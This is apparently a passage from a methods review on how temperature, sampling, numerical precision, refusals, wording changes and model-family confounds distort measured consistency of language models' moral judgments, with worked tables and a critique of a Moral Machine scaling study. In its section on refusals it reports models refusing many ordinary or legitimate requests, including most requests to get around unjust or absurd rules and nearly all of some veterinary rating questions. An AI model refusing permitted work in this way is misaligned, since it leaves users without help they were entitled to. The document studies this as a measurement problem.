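Researchers who sample at a higher temperature need to know how often answers change when the wording stays the same. Van Nuenen measured this on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all run at a temperature of 0.4, blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict.

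Another model rewrote each post in several ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. Each model also judged the original post three times, and the baseline is the share of posts on which those three verdicts were not all the same.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view edits | Three runs not unanimous | Expected chance flips |
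|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Average | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

The last column gives the approximate flip rate expected from chance alone when each new verdict is compared with the most common of the three originals. Subtracting the three-run baseline from the surface-edit flips instead would make the average effect negative, because three answers have more chances to disagree than two.

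The four models have almost the same flip rate after surface edits, but the baselines suggest that the flips have different causes. Chance could account for all of DeepSeek V3's flips but at most about a third of GPT-4.1's, so surface edits seem to affect GPT-4.1's verdicts. The study's overall conclusion that flip rates after surface edits are largely within the noise doesn't reflect this difference. Flip rates after point-of-view edits exceed the baseline in every model, whichever baseline figure is used.

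The study also found that two models' answers varied by different amounts at the same temperature. On 200 of the posts, van Nuenen drew 15 verdicts per model and calculated their entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. These figures can't show whether GPT-4.1's lower entropy comes from stronger leans or greater sharpness.

The correlation between this entropy and the flip rate ranges across the models from 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's abstract, but from 0.23 to 0.49 in its results section. The lower figures are safer to use because they were calculated with the reference verdict from one run and the entropy from the other 14. Without this separation, an unusual verdict in one run could inflate the correlation by raising both the entropy and the number of flips. The higher figures may come from an analysis that didn't separate the runs.

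### Baselines for averages and for paraphrases

A baseline is useful only if it measures the same quantity as the effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families which of two groups of people to save. They then added a short cue in favour of one group, such as a claim that a helpful assistant would prefer that group, and repeated the test with the cue favouring the other group. They applied the same method to BBQ, a test of social bias, and to DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts.

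They ran every baseline twice at temperature 1 to see how far the choice rates moved without a cue.

| Benchmark | Average shift with a cue | Average shift on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

This is a suitable control for their claim, because both columns measure changes in an average choice rate. Sampling noise can't explain shifts of 12 to 18 points. But the small second-run shifts don't mean that individual answers were stable. If a model chose at random between two options on each of 800 questions, about half of its answers would differ on a second run, yet its overall choice rate would typically move by only about 2 points. Subtracting 2 points from that model's flip rate would leave nearly all of the sampling noise in place.

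In *Framing Matters*, the baseline rate of flips between paraphrases averages 11% to 23%, depending on the model and on which part of the text the researchers reworded. Each decision was already a majority vote over several sampled answers, so voting had not made the models stable.

The researchers also recorded how far the distribution of answers moved in each flip. In one comparison, three models of similar size changed their majority decision at broadly similar rates, on between 18.0% and 21.5% of paraphrases. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 18.0%, and on 14.1% it flipped even though the probability of each answer moved by less than 15 percentage points. These small movements account for most of Llama's flips, and they were probably cases close to an even split, where a slight change in wording or in the sample can reverse the majority. Most of the flips by the Mistral and Qwen models involved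 larger movements.

### Sample counts and majority votes

Some consistency scores depend on how many answers a researcher draws. One is the swing between the highest and lowest endorsement rates, which sampling error alone can raise above zero. If framing has no effect, the expected swing with four variants is approximately

2.06 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the probability of endorsing the action and *n* is the number of samples per variant.

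| Samples per variant | Endorses 50% of the time | Endorses 90% of the time | Always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |

None of these models responds to framing, yet their scores differ. If models become more decisive with size, this bias alone makes the score fall as size increases. Unequal sample counts can add to that trend or hide it. For example, Didenko and colleagues drew 50 answers per scenario from three of the models they tested and 30 from the rest, although they don't use this score.

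Elkins and Chun's correction for this bias matters most among the steadiest models. GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had nearly identical raw scores of 0.179 and 0.181, but their corrected scores were 0.157 and 0.073.

This correction is probably too large for unstable models. When framings have very different endorsement rates, the same two are usually the highest and the lowest, and their sampling errors tend to cancel out over many dilemmas. The correction lowered the score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 0.857 to 0.804, so the corrected score may slightly understate the model's instability.

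Researchers who compare two variants can avoid the problem by estimating the squared difference between their probabilities. If *p̂* and *q̂* are the observed rates from *n* samples each, an unbiased estimate is

(*p̂* − *q̂*)² − [*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *q̂*(1 − *q̂*)] / (*n* − 1)

Individual estimates can be negative, and the researcher has to keep those values when averaging, because setting them to zero would bring the bias back. The estimate removes the effect of the sample count, but it still depends on sharpness, as the last row of the first table shows.

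Majority voting is another common remedy. As the number of votes grows, the majority answer approaches the model's most likely answer, which is what temperature 0 returns. In the two-model example, taking the majority of five answers at temperature 1 gives flip rates of 37% and 18%, so most of the artificial gap remains. With 25 votes, the two rates are within about 2 points of each other. Three or five votes are therefore too few to remove the effect of sharpness.

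Yagubyan's results also suggest that the number of votes needed varies with the question. A single verdict matched the majority verdict from 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials on average. On the less stable questions, reaching even 90% took 15 trials.

Repeating a prompt reduces only the randomness in the answer to that fixed prompt. Once that randomness is small, using a limited budget for more prompt variants or more dilemmas usually improves the estimate more than adding repeats. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

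### Provider defaults and reasoning modes

A researcher who leaves the temperature unset gets the provider's default. In Yagubyan's study the default was 1, but vendors recommend different values for different models, so using defaults can mean comparing one model at a high temperature with another at a low one. Defaults are suitable for studying reliability in use, but not for isolating an effect of size. Providers can also update a model without announcing it, as Elkins and Chun warn, so a baseline from one month may not apply to answers collected in another.

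Some commercial services don't let users set the temperature in reasoning mode, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so researchers can't run every model at temperature 0. If they use temperature 0 for small open models and the fixed setting for large commercial ones, the decoding method changes along with size. The simplest alternative is to sample repeatedly both with and without reasoning, and to use a separate baseline for each.

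Even where researchers can set the temperature, it applies to every word of a model's reasoning, so lowering it can change which verdict is most common. Suppose a model begins its reasoning by mentioning harm 40% of the time and then always chooses A. Its three other openings each have a probability of 20% and always lead to B. At temperature 1, the model chooses B 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it chooses A about 57% of the time. At temperature 0, it always chooses A because it always uses the most likely opening, even though B is its most common verdict at temperature 1.

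Turning on reasoning can also greatly change the measured sensitivity to wording. In Elkins and Chun's audit, the version of Grok 4.1 with reasoning had a swing of 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the version without it. Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and stated user preferences but strengthened the effect of worked examples in the prompt.

Reasoning models are also sensitive to how the task is set up. Four reasoning models in van Nuenen's study changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the task format changed, compared with roughly 22% to 28% for ordinary models under structured formats. For the ordinary models, the changes included asking for the explanation before the verdict and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate message that tells the model how to behave. Moving the instructions changed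 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, on 100 unedited posts each. Researchers who place instructions differently for different models could mistake this effect for an effect of size.

### Numerical precision and serving

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the computer rounds numbers as it calculates. The float32 format stores each number in 32 bits, while float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits and round more coarsely. Quantisation compresses a model further, often by storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

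Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested how much rounding affects a model's replies when users challenge its correct answers to factual questions. They used temperature 0 and labelled each reply as correct, incorrect, retracted or unclear. The labels matched those from float32 in 88.4% of cases for bfloat16 and 89.6% for float16. Both rates were below the 95% agreement they had required in advance, so they ran all eight of their models in float32.

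Rounding changes the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. However, the replies could be up to 150 tokens long, and one changed token alters the context for everything after it. A one-letter answer to a moral question has far fewer tokens that rounding could change, so the effect there is probably smaller. The grading may also have contributed. Another language model labeled the replies and agreed with a human on 81% of 200 replies, so a trivial difference in wording could have changed some labels.

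Rounding can change a model's labels without raising its flip rate. If the model answers both variants at the same precision, rounding may change some pairs from agreement to disagreement and others the opposite way. When the two variants run under different conditions, rounding can cause flips directly.

Commercial services can create such differences without the researcher's knowledge, because they process many users' requests in batches and the composition of a batch can affect the rounding. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open-weight model produced 80 different replies to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. With software designed to make the calculations independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical, but such deterministic settings can slow a system by about a third. In GYROval itself, agreement between repeated answers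 at temperature 0 ranged from 91.7% to 100%, with a median of about 99.5%. The baseline inconsistency at temperature 0 is therefore usually small, but researchers still have to measure it for each model.

The software used to run the models also matters. Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same models in two programs and found that the models' replies at temperature 0 differed often enough to distort a small effect, so they never compared results across the two programs.

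Numerical precision can vary with model size because researchers often run small models on their own computers in compressed form and use large ones through a provider. Elkins and Chun did this in their audit, and they acknowledge that it confounds the correlation they found between size and sensitivity to framing. The same amount of rounding might also affect small models more if their answers are more often nearly tied, although neither study tests this.

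Researchers can measure the effect of compression directly by running one model on the same dilemmas and variants at full precision and in compressed form, then comparing the flip rates. Compressing the larger open models in the same way would keep precision constant across sizes. Researchers can't do this for commercial models, whose providers rarely disclose the precision they use.

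## Missing answers and rewordings that change the meaning

Even with a suitable temperature and enough samples, language models sometimes refuse to answer, hedge or return text that a program can't parse. Most studies exclude these replies, so if the share excluded varies with model size, the flip rate can also vary with size.

### Which models fail to answer

Models fail to answer for different reasons. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about outcomes such as shutdown and memory loss, using five prompt formats. Five gave a usable answer at least 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one 63% of the time and refused 18% of the time. Hermes 3 gave one 37% of the time, and 54% of its replies were malformed, partly because many hit the length limit.

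Llama 3.1 70B, which gave usable answers 91% of the time, has the same base model and number of parameters as Hermes 3, so the gap between their rates must come from later training or from how they were run. These questions were about an AI's own interests, so the rates may differ for moral dilemmas.

Small models can refuse questions about people more often than larger ones do. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Gemma 2 9B declined to answer 99% of one type of direct question about individuals, while most of the larger models almost always answered. When the researchers presented the same information as an easy puzzle, Gemma declined 3% of the time.

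A small change in the prompt or settings can determine whether a model answers. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Llama 2 gave a valid answer to 93% of dilemmas without a persona, but to only 11% when it had to answer as a man. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 rating questions about two veterinary dilemmas when reasoning was switched off, but none when it had a fixed reasoning budget.

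Some apparent refusals are only formatting errors. Samway and colleagues noticed this when they repeated questions until models gave a valid decision. The measured refusal rate therefore also depends on how many attempts a researcher allows.

A refusal doesn't show which answer the model favours. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75% of these requests, although in 58% of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve compliance. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the models it examined represent the decision to refuse separately from moral judgment. This is a reason not to count a refusal as a "no", though it doesn't prove that refusal and moral judgment are independent.

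### How dropping refusals can halve a flip rate

Suppose two models face 100 dilemmas, each in two variants. If they answered everything, both would flip on 4 of the 80 easier dilemmas and 6 of the 20 hardest, for a flip rate of 10%. The smaller model answers everything, but the larger one refuses both variants of 10 of the hardest dilemmas and one variant of each of the other 10.

| Treatment of refusals | Smaller model | Larger model |
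|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair with a refusal | 10% | 5% |
| Drop the same dilemmas for both models | 5% | 5% |
| Count a refusal as a third answer | 10% | 14% |
| Force a choice, assuming the larger model then guesses | 10% | 14% |
| Best case: no refused pair would have flipped | 10% | 4% |
| Worst case: every refused pair would have flipped | 10% | 24% |

Dropping refusals halves the larger model's flip rate, which makes consistency appear to depend on model size when it doesn't. Dropping them would be safe only if refusals were unrelated to how likely the answer was to change.

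Dropping the same dilemmas for every model removes the false trend but makes the test easier. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which put questions from a European social survey to language models, excluded any question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that human respondents had most often declined to answer.

Counting a refusal as a third answer suits studies of what users experience, since someone who gets advice under one wording and a refusal under another receives inconsistent treatment. But a model that refuses everything then has a flip rate of zero. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that read images, avoids this by reporting how often replies move between each pair of categories. Reporting the same rates for moral dilemmas would separate reversed verdicts from refusals.

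Researchers can also fill in the missing values, but this affects the score too. Scherrer and colleagues entered a likelihood of 0.5 for any form without a valid reply, so a model that refused all six forms of a MoralChoice question would get a perfect consistency score of 1.00. A model that chose the same action on three forms and refused the other three would get 0.69, although it never contradicted itself. As a check on their main analysis, Didenko and colleagues filled gaps with the most common response to the item. This would tend to make a model look more consistent when consistency is measured by a flip rate, because the added answers agree with the majority.

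The best- and worst-case bounds assume only that each missing answer would have been one of the two options. If the bounds for two models don't overlap, the missing answers can't explain the difference between their measured flip rates. If they overlap, as in this example, the data can't show which model is more consistent.

### Refusals in a trolley-problem replication

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, shows how much refusals can matter. He repeated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had reported that an OpenAI reasoning model was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge.

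The original prompt mentions the trolley problem by name and asks, "Should I pull the lever?" In 100 trials, GPT-4o answered yes 14 times, answered no 17 times, and gave no clear answer in the other 69. When the prompt described the situation instead of naming it, GPT-4o answered yes every time. Himmelreich concludes that the low rate of yes answers to the original prompt came from refusals triggered by its wording, not from a moral objection to pulling the lever.

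The number of refusals also depends on how researchers define them. In a larger run of 1,000 trials, Himmelreich found that refusals made up 13.7% of GPT-4o's replies if he counted only short refusals, but 43.6% if he counted every reply with refusal language, including those that went on to discuss the dilemma. A program that detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" could also make refusal rates appear to change with model size. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 14% of Qwen3-8B's refusals and 61% of Qwen3-32B's included apology or regret, although the way Llama models refused barely changed between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

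Himmelreich also reversed the order of the permitted answers, from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". The next table shows how often an answer to one version would differ from an answer to the other, calculated from his footbridge results.

| Model | Refusals dropped | Refusals counted as separate answers | Best and worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 0–3% |
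| o3-mini | 17% | 50% | 4–86% |
| o3 | 18% | 58% | 10–59% |

GPT-4o is more consistent than the smaller GPT-4o-mini under every treatment. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, refused so often that their flip rates are almost unknown. Dropping the refusals would give both models a flip rate of about 18% and hide how uncertain those rates are.

These rates may also change over time. Nine days after the 1,000-trial run, the same version of GPT-4o answered yes to the same trolley prompt 14% of the time, down from 30%.

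### Human coding of forced choices

Forcing a model to choose an answer hides its uncertainty. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, the models briefly explained each "agree" or "disagree" answer. Two trained annotators classified the stance in 198 of these replies as support, opposition, permissible but not required, uncertain, or a refusal.

The audit's binary scoring counted 102 of the replies as endorsing the action. The annotators found that 39 of these, or 38% (95% interval 29% to 48%), did not endorse it. In 25 of the 39, the explanation opposed the action, and most of the rest were uncertain or refused to take a side. Of all 198 replies, 13% gave reasoning that contradicted the stated decision.

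The rate was 32% for the small open-weight models, compared with 4.5% for American commercial models and 3% for Chinese ones. Such errors can create a trend in flip rates. If a model's real view flips on a share *f* of dilemmas, and each stated decision has an independent probability *e* of being the opposite of that view, then

observed flip rate = *f* + 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*f*)

If the real flip rate is 10%, error rates of 32% and 4.5% give observed flip rates of 45% and 17%. These figures only illustrate how large the effect could be, because the actual contradictions were more common under one framing than the others.

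The coding also changes what the audit shows about negation. With binary scoring, average endorsement across the 16 models rose from about 28% for "should" to 42% for "should not", whereas the human-coded estimates fell from 34% to 26%. This reversal is uncertain because only 48 of the coded replies came from framings without "not". The models also wrote their explanations after committing to a decision, so the explanation isn't necessarily a better guide to their view than the decision.

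Using a language model to label replies can hide abstentions. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on 81% of replies but never used the labels for abstaining. Huang's judge models, which classified decisions written in free text, could label a reply as making no clear commitment. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether the reply had committed to an action.

### Variants that ask different questions

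Two variants may also have different correct answers. "They should do it" and "they should not do it" can't both be true, but both are false when the action is optional.

| Status of the action | "They should do it" | "They should not do it" | "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Agree | Disagree | Yes |
| Optional | Disagree | Disagree | Yes |
| Forbidden | Disagree | Agree | No |

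The polarity audits count disagreement with "should not" as endorsement, so a model that correctly rejects both "should" and "should not" for an optional action appears to reverse its view. Suppose a small model treats every action as either required or forbidden and flips on 20% of dilemmas because it misreads them. A larger model never misreads but considers 25% of the actions optional. The larger model would have the higher flip rate, 25%, even though its answers are fully coherent.

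This probably explains little of the instability in the audits, where the human coders found almost no such judgments. But the models wrote only brief explanations, and a model could reject both statements without mentioning that the action was optional.

Rewording a question can also change its meaning in studies of human moral judgment. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* criticises experiments that ask whether an act is "appropriate", because the word could mean permitted or required. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes experiments in which people judged transgressions more severely when asked whether they were "wrong" than when asked whether they were "forbidden", and answered "Is it acceptable to…?" differently from "Would you…?". The MoralChoice question forms may have a similar problem, since one asks what the model would do and another asks which action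 it prefers.

Himmelreich's replication included both "Should I?" and "Is it morally permissible?". The table gives the share of yes answers in all 100 trials, including those that ended in a refusal or an unclear reply.

| Model | Trolley, "Should I?" | Trolley, "permissible?" | Footbridge, "Should I?" | Footbridge, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
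| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 97% | 5% | 9% |

Anything one should do is also permissible, so a coherent respondent can say an action is permissible more often than they say one should do it, but not less often. All eight comparisons fit this pattern. But a study that treated the two questions as equivalent would record a flip rate for GPT-4o-mini of 86% on the footbridge dilemma and 0% on the trolley problem. For GPT-4o, the rates would be 0% and 55% with refusals dropped. GPT-4o, the larger model, would therefore look more consistent on the footbridge dilemma and less consistent on the trolley problem.

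The pattern doesn't prove that the models understood the distinction. Refusals account for much of the change in GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o-mini may have favoured the word "yes", at least on the trolley problem. It always said yes to pulling the lever, but it chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91% of the time when a negated version offered that answer.

### Checking that variants are equivalent

Researchers can ask people to rate whether two wordings mean the same thing. This catches obvious changes in meaning, but raters may overlook a difference that affects their own answers. For example, someone might consider "wrong" and "forbidden" interchangeable and still judge an act more harshly when the question uses "wrong".

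Constructing variants by a logical rule is more exact. "It is permissible to do it" and "it is not permissible to do it" are negations of each other, so exactly one is correct. Huang changed only "approve" to "oppose", which keeps everything else constant, but acknowledges that yes/no answers can't fully separate inconsistency from neutrality or from a different reading of the question. Someone may neither approve of an action nor oppose it. Logical rules also don't account for what a wording implies in conversation, and they can produce sentences that few people would use.

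Researchers can also measure how often people change their answers on the same pairs. If people rarely do and a model often does, a difference in meaning probably isn't the reason. If people also change their answers often, the result is harder to interpret, because the variants may differ in meaning or people may share the model's bias. People who see both versions may remember their first answer, which makes them less likely to change it. Showing each version to a different group avoids this but measures only the average shift.

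Researchers could also ask models to rate the action directly, as *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* did with a seven-point scale on which 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. From each model's ratings, they could work out which answers to "should" and "should not" would be coherent, and count only departures from those answers as inconsistent. This works only if the ratings themselves stay stable when the question is reworded.

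A simpler test counts only combinations of answers that no coherent view allows, such as agreeing with both "should" and "should not". But a model that always replies "disagree" would pass, so researchers would still need to check whether the model gives the same answer regardless of the question.

### The share of clear-cut dilemmas

Even when no answers are missing and every rewording keeps the meaning, the apparent effect of size depends on which dilemmas a benchmark contains. Any competent model should rarely change its answer when a clear-cut dilemma is reworded. If a small model changes its answer on 20% of clear-cut dilemmas and a large one on 1%, while both change theirs on 25% of ambiguous ones, a benchmark with a larger share of clear-cut dilemmas will show a larger effect of size.

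| Share of clear-cut dilemmas | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 3.4% |

The same two models show almost no difference on the first benchmark and a sixfold difference on the last. They are equally unstable on ambiguous dilemmas, so the difference comes entirely from the clear-cut ones, where the small model may lack competence. Dropping refusals on hard dilemmas has a similar effect, because it raises the share of clear-cut dilemmas for the models that refuse most.

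Huang found that a small average bias can have different causes, depending on how many dilemmas a model is close to undecided on. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet the answer word had almost no effect on it, so it seems robust to changes in that word. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little overall bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model suggests that large effects of word and position cancelled out. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the same dilemmas couldn't show how susceptible it was.

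Reporting clear-cut and ambiguous dilemmas separately prevents the proportion of each from determining the trend with model size, and researchers can compare benchmarks by giving each group a fixed weight across them. They still have to decide which dilemmas are clear-cut. Classifying dilemmas by how much people agree on them gives the same groups for every model, but a particular model may be nearly as likely to choose either answer to a dilemma that people find easy. Classifying them by each model's own certainty avoids that problem, but it means comparing models on different dilemmas.

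## Comparisons across model families

Researchers need models of many sizes to find a trend with size, and few developers release enough of them. Most studies therefore plot models from several developers together and fit one line to all the points. Because those developers trained their models differently, the line can't show what would happen if one developer made the same model larger.

### What differs besides size

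Pretraining data varies in content and amount, so a small model may have been trained on more text than one many times its size. Sauter and Schirmer found that small models trained on enough text can be undecided just as rarely as far larger ones.

Preference tuning also varies between model families. The developer of a large commercial model can usually spend more on human feedback and on testing for contradictory answers, but developers rarely publish how much of either they did. Release date is another confound, because training methods improve from year to year. If a sample contains old small models and new large ones, several years of progress will look like an effect of size.

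Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, may make the smaller model's answers more consistent than the larger one's. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) scored how coherent models' preferences between pairs of statements were. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. The paper suggests distillation as a possible reason but doesn't test it.

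Hosting also tends to change with size, and with it numerical precision and default settings.

### A pooled trend that reverses within families

These differences can do more than exaggerate a trend. In Simpson's paradox, a trend in the combined data has the opposite direction from the trend in every group. Suppose a researcher tests two imaginary families, one lightly tuned and one heavily tuned:

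| Family | Size | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly tuned | 1B | 30% |
| Lightly tuned | 10B | 32% |
| Heavily tuned | 30B | 10% |
| Heavily tuned | 300B | 12% |

In both families, the larger model flips more often, by 2 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size. But a straight line fitted to all four models, with size on a logarithmic scale, falls by 8.7 percentage points per tenfold increase. The fit looks reasonable, accounting for 59% of the variation in flip rates, but the line falls because the heavily tuned family also has the larger models.

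The mistake affects predictions made from the pooled line. If the 1B model were enlarged to 300B and its family's trend continued, its flip rate would be about 35%, but the pooled line predicts about 10%.

A regression that gives each family its own starting level recovers the correct answer. It estimates that the flip rate rises by 2 points per tenfold increase in size, and that the heavily tuned family's rate is 23 points lower at any size. This depends on the researcher labelling the families correctly. If the researcher put both families in a single group called "Other", the family term would be the same for all four models and the slope would return to −8.7.

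The 23-point gap is less certain than the slope. The two families have no model size in common, so estimating the gap requires extending each family's trend line to sizes where that family has no models. A 30B model from the lightly tuned family would allow a direct comparison.

### Takemoto's scaling study

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, by Kazuhiro Takemoto, is one of the most extensive attempts to separate the effect of model size on moral judgment from the effect of model family. It uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. An earlier study of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), found that proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close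 to human preferences.

The new study covers 75 model configurations with from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Some are versions of the same model, or the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Standard models judged 10,000 scenarios and reasoning models judged 5,000. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the age of the people at risk and whether they were crossing legally.

For each factor, Takemoto estimated how much it changed the probability that the model would spare a group. This gives nine numbers per model, *m*₁ to *m*₉, which he compared with the corresponding human numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₉:

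D = √Σ(*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²

The distance D fell with model size S according to a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Distance from human preferences is about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in model size, so the largest model should be about 56% closer to those preferences than the smallest. The R² was 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance. A typical model lies 20 to 25% above or below the fitted line, which is about as much as distance changes with a tenfold change in size.

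Takemoto then asked whether the trend could be due to something else. He fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates an overall effect of size while allowing each family to depart from it:

log₁₀ D = (*a* + *a*_f) + (*b* + *b*_f) log₁₀ S + other terms

Here *a* and *b* are the overall intercept and slope, and *a*_f and *b*_f are the adjustments for family *f*. The other terms are the model's release date, whether it used extended reasoning, and an interaction that lets the effect of reasoning vary with size.

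He argues that the controls are adequate, citing a slope for size of −0.12 in the full regression, close to the −0.10 from the simple regression. Adding release date didn't improve the fit (p = 0.76), and the residuals after accounting for size did not correlate with date. When he fitted each family separately, the slopes were mostly negative. He also argues that models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the scenarios combine nine factors in too many ways for them to have appeared word for word in the training data.

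In the regression, the trend is also weaker for reasoning models. Adding the interaction of 0.057 to the slope of −0.12 gives −0.063, so a tenfold increase in size is associated with a distance only about 14% smaller. At 1 billion parameters, the estimated distance is about 30% smaller for reasoning models than for standard models, but this difference shrinks to zero at roughly 500 billion. A chart that combined small standard models with large reasoning models, or the reverse, would give a different slope from either group alone.

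### How much the controls can rule out

The regression has five groups: DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other". The "Other" group includes OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and models from Mistral. Within this group, size can vary with the developer, as in the example of the two mislabelled families, and the regression cannot correct for this.

Five groups are also very few for estimating how much families differ. The estimated correlation between the intercept and slope adjustments is −1.00, which would mean that a family's intercept exactly determines its slope and that all the family lines cross at one size, about 13 billion parameters. Real families are unlikely to follow such an exact pattern. A correlation of −1 or 1 usually means that the data can't support separate estimates of the two quantities.

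Other figures support the same conclusion. As Takemoto added terms to the regression, the estimated standard deviation of the family intercepts went from 0.042 to 0.040, then 0.005, then 0.019. In the full regression, the test of the size effect has only about 6 degrees of freedom, despite the 75 configurations.

A regression with random effects estimates the effect of size by combining comparisons within model families with comparisons between them. When it estimates that families barely differ, it gives the comparisons between families nearly full weight, so its slope stays close to that of the pooled line. Agreement between the two slopes is then weak evidence that the regression controlled for family, and the small estimated differences between families don't rule out family as a confound.

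The separate family lines are more reliable, because differences between developers can't affect the slope within Llama or Qwen. They are evidence against a complete reversal like the one in the example above. However, each group has only 8 to 19 configurations, and Takemoto notes that the power to detect a trend varies across groups. Models within a family can also come from different generations. A stricter test would give each developer's family its own fixed intercept, so that only differences within families could affect the estimated slope.

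The sample limits the control for release date, since 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. Takemoto acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of size would take controlled experiments that are impractical with models this large.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so the study plots their models by size estimates from a paper about detecting errors in clinical notes. Random errors in these estimates would probably make the fitted trend shallower than the true one. But if the estimates are partly based on how well the models perform, they could create a trend where none exists.

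Finally, all the models ran with default sampling settings, which vary between vendors. Averaging over thousands of scenarios removes most of the random noise, but a higher temperature still moves all nine numbers towards zero.

### Agreement with humans is not consistency

Even if the trend is entirely due to size, it concerns agreement with human preferences, and a model can agree with people on average without answering consistently. Suppose people spare the young 70% of the time and the elderly 30%, a difference of 0.4. Three imaginary models judge many scenarios that differ only in age:

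| Model | Difference in favour of the young | Distance from humans | Two answers to the same scenario differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Spares the young 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0 | 42% |
| Always spares the young | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0% |

The perfectly consistent model is the furthest from human preferences, even further than the model that guesses. The model that matches people exactly contradicts itself 42% of the time. This is because the human figure is an average over many people, each of whom may be quite consistent, while the model has to reproduce the whole population's disagreement in its own answers.

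*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), the original study of four models, found that models might lean towards more uncompromising decisions than people do. Making such a model less decisive would bring it closer to human preferences but make its repeated answers less consistent.

The claim that larger models are more predictable is based instead on how closely models fall to the line in Takemoto's chart. Small models were widely scattered around the line and large ones were closer to it, which he describes as "more reliable and consistent moral judgment capabilities at scale". But each model contributes one point, so the scatter shows how much models differ from one another. Large models could all fall on the line even if each one changed its answer every time a question was reworded.

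Takemoto offers two explanations for the narrower scatter and leaves the choice between them to future work. Larger models may be converging on a shared moral profile, or they may have become more consistent internally. A third possibility is that developers of large models use similar data and tuning. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving each model the same scenarios in several wordings and measuring how often its answers change.

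### Moral Machine answers under small prompt changes

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) almost exactly reproduced Takemoto's 2024 results for Llama 2 7B on the Moral Machine scenarios. They then renamed the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model's apparent preferences almost entirely reversed, because it now nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

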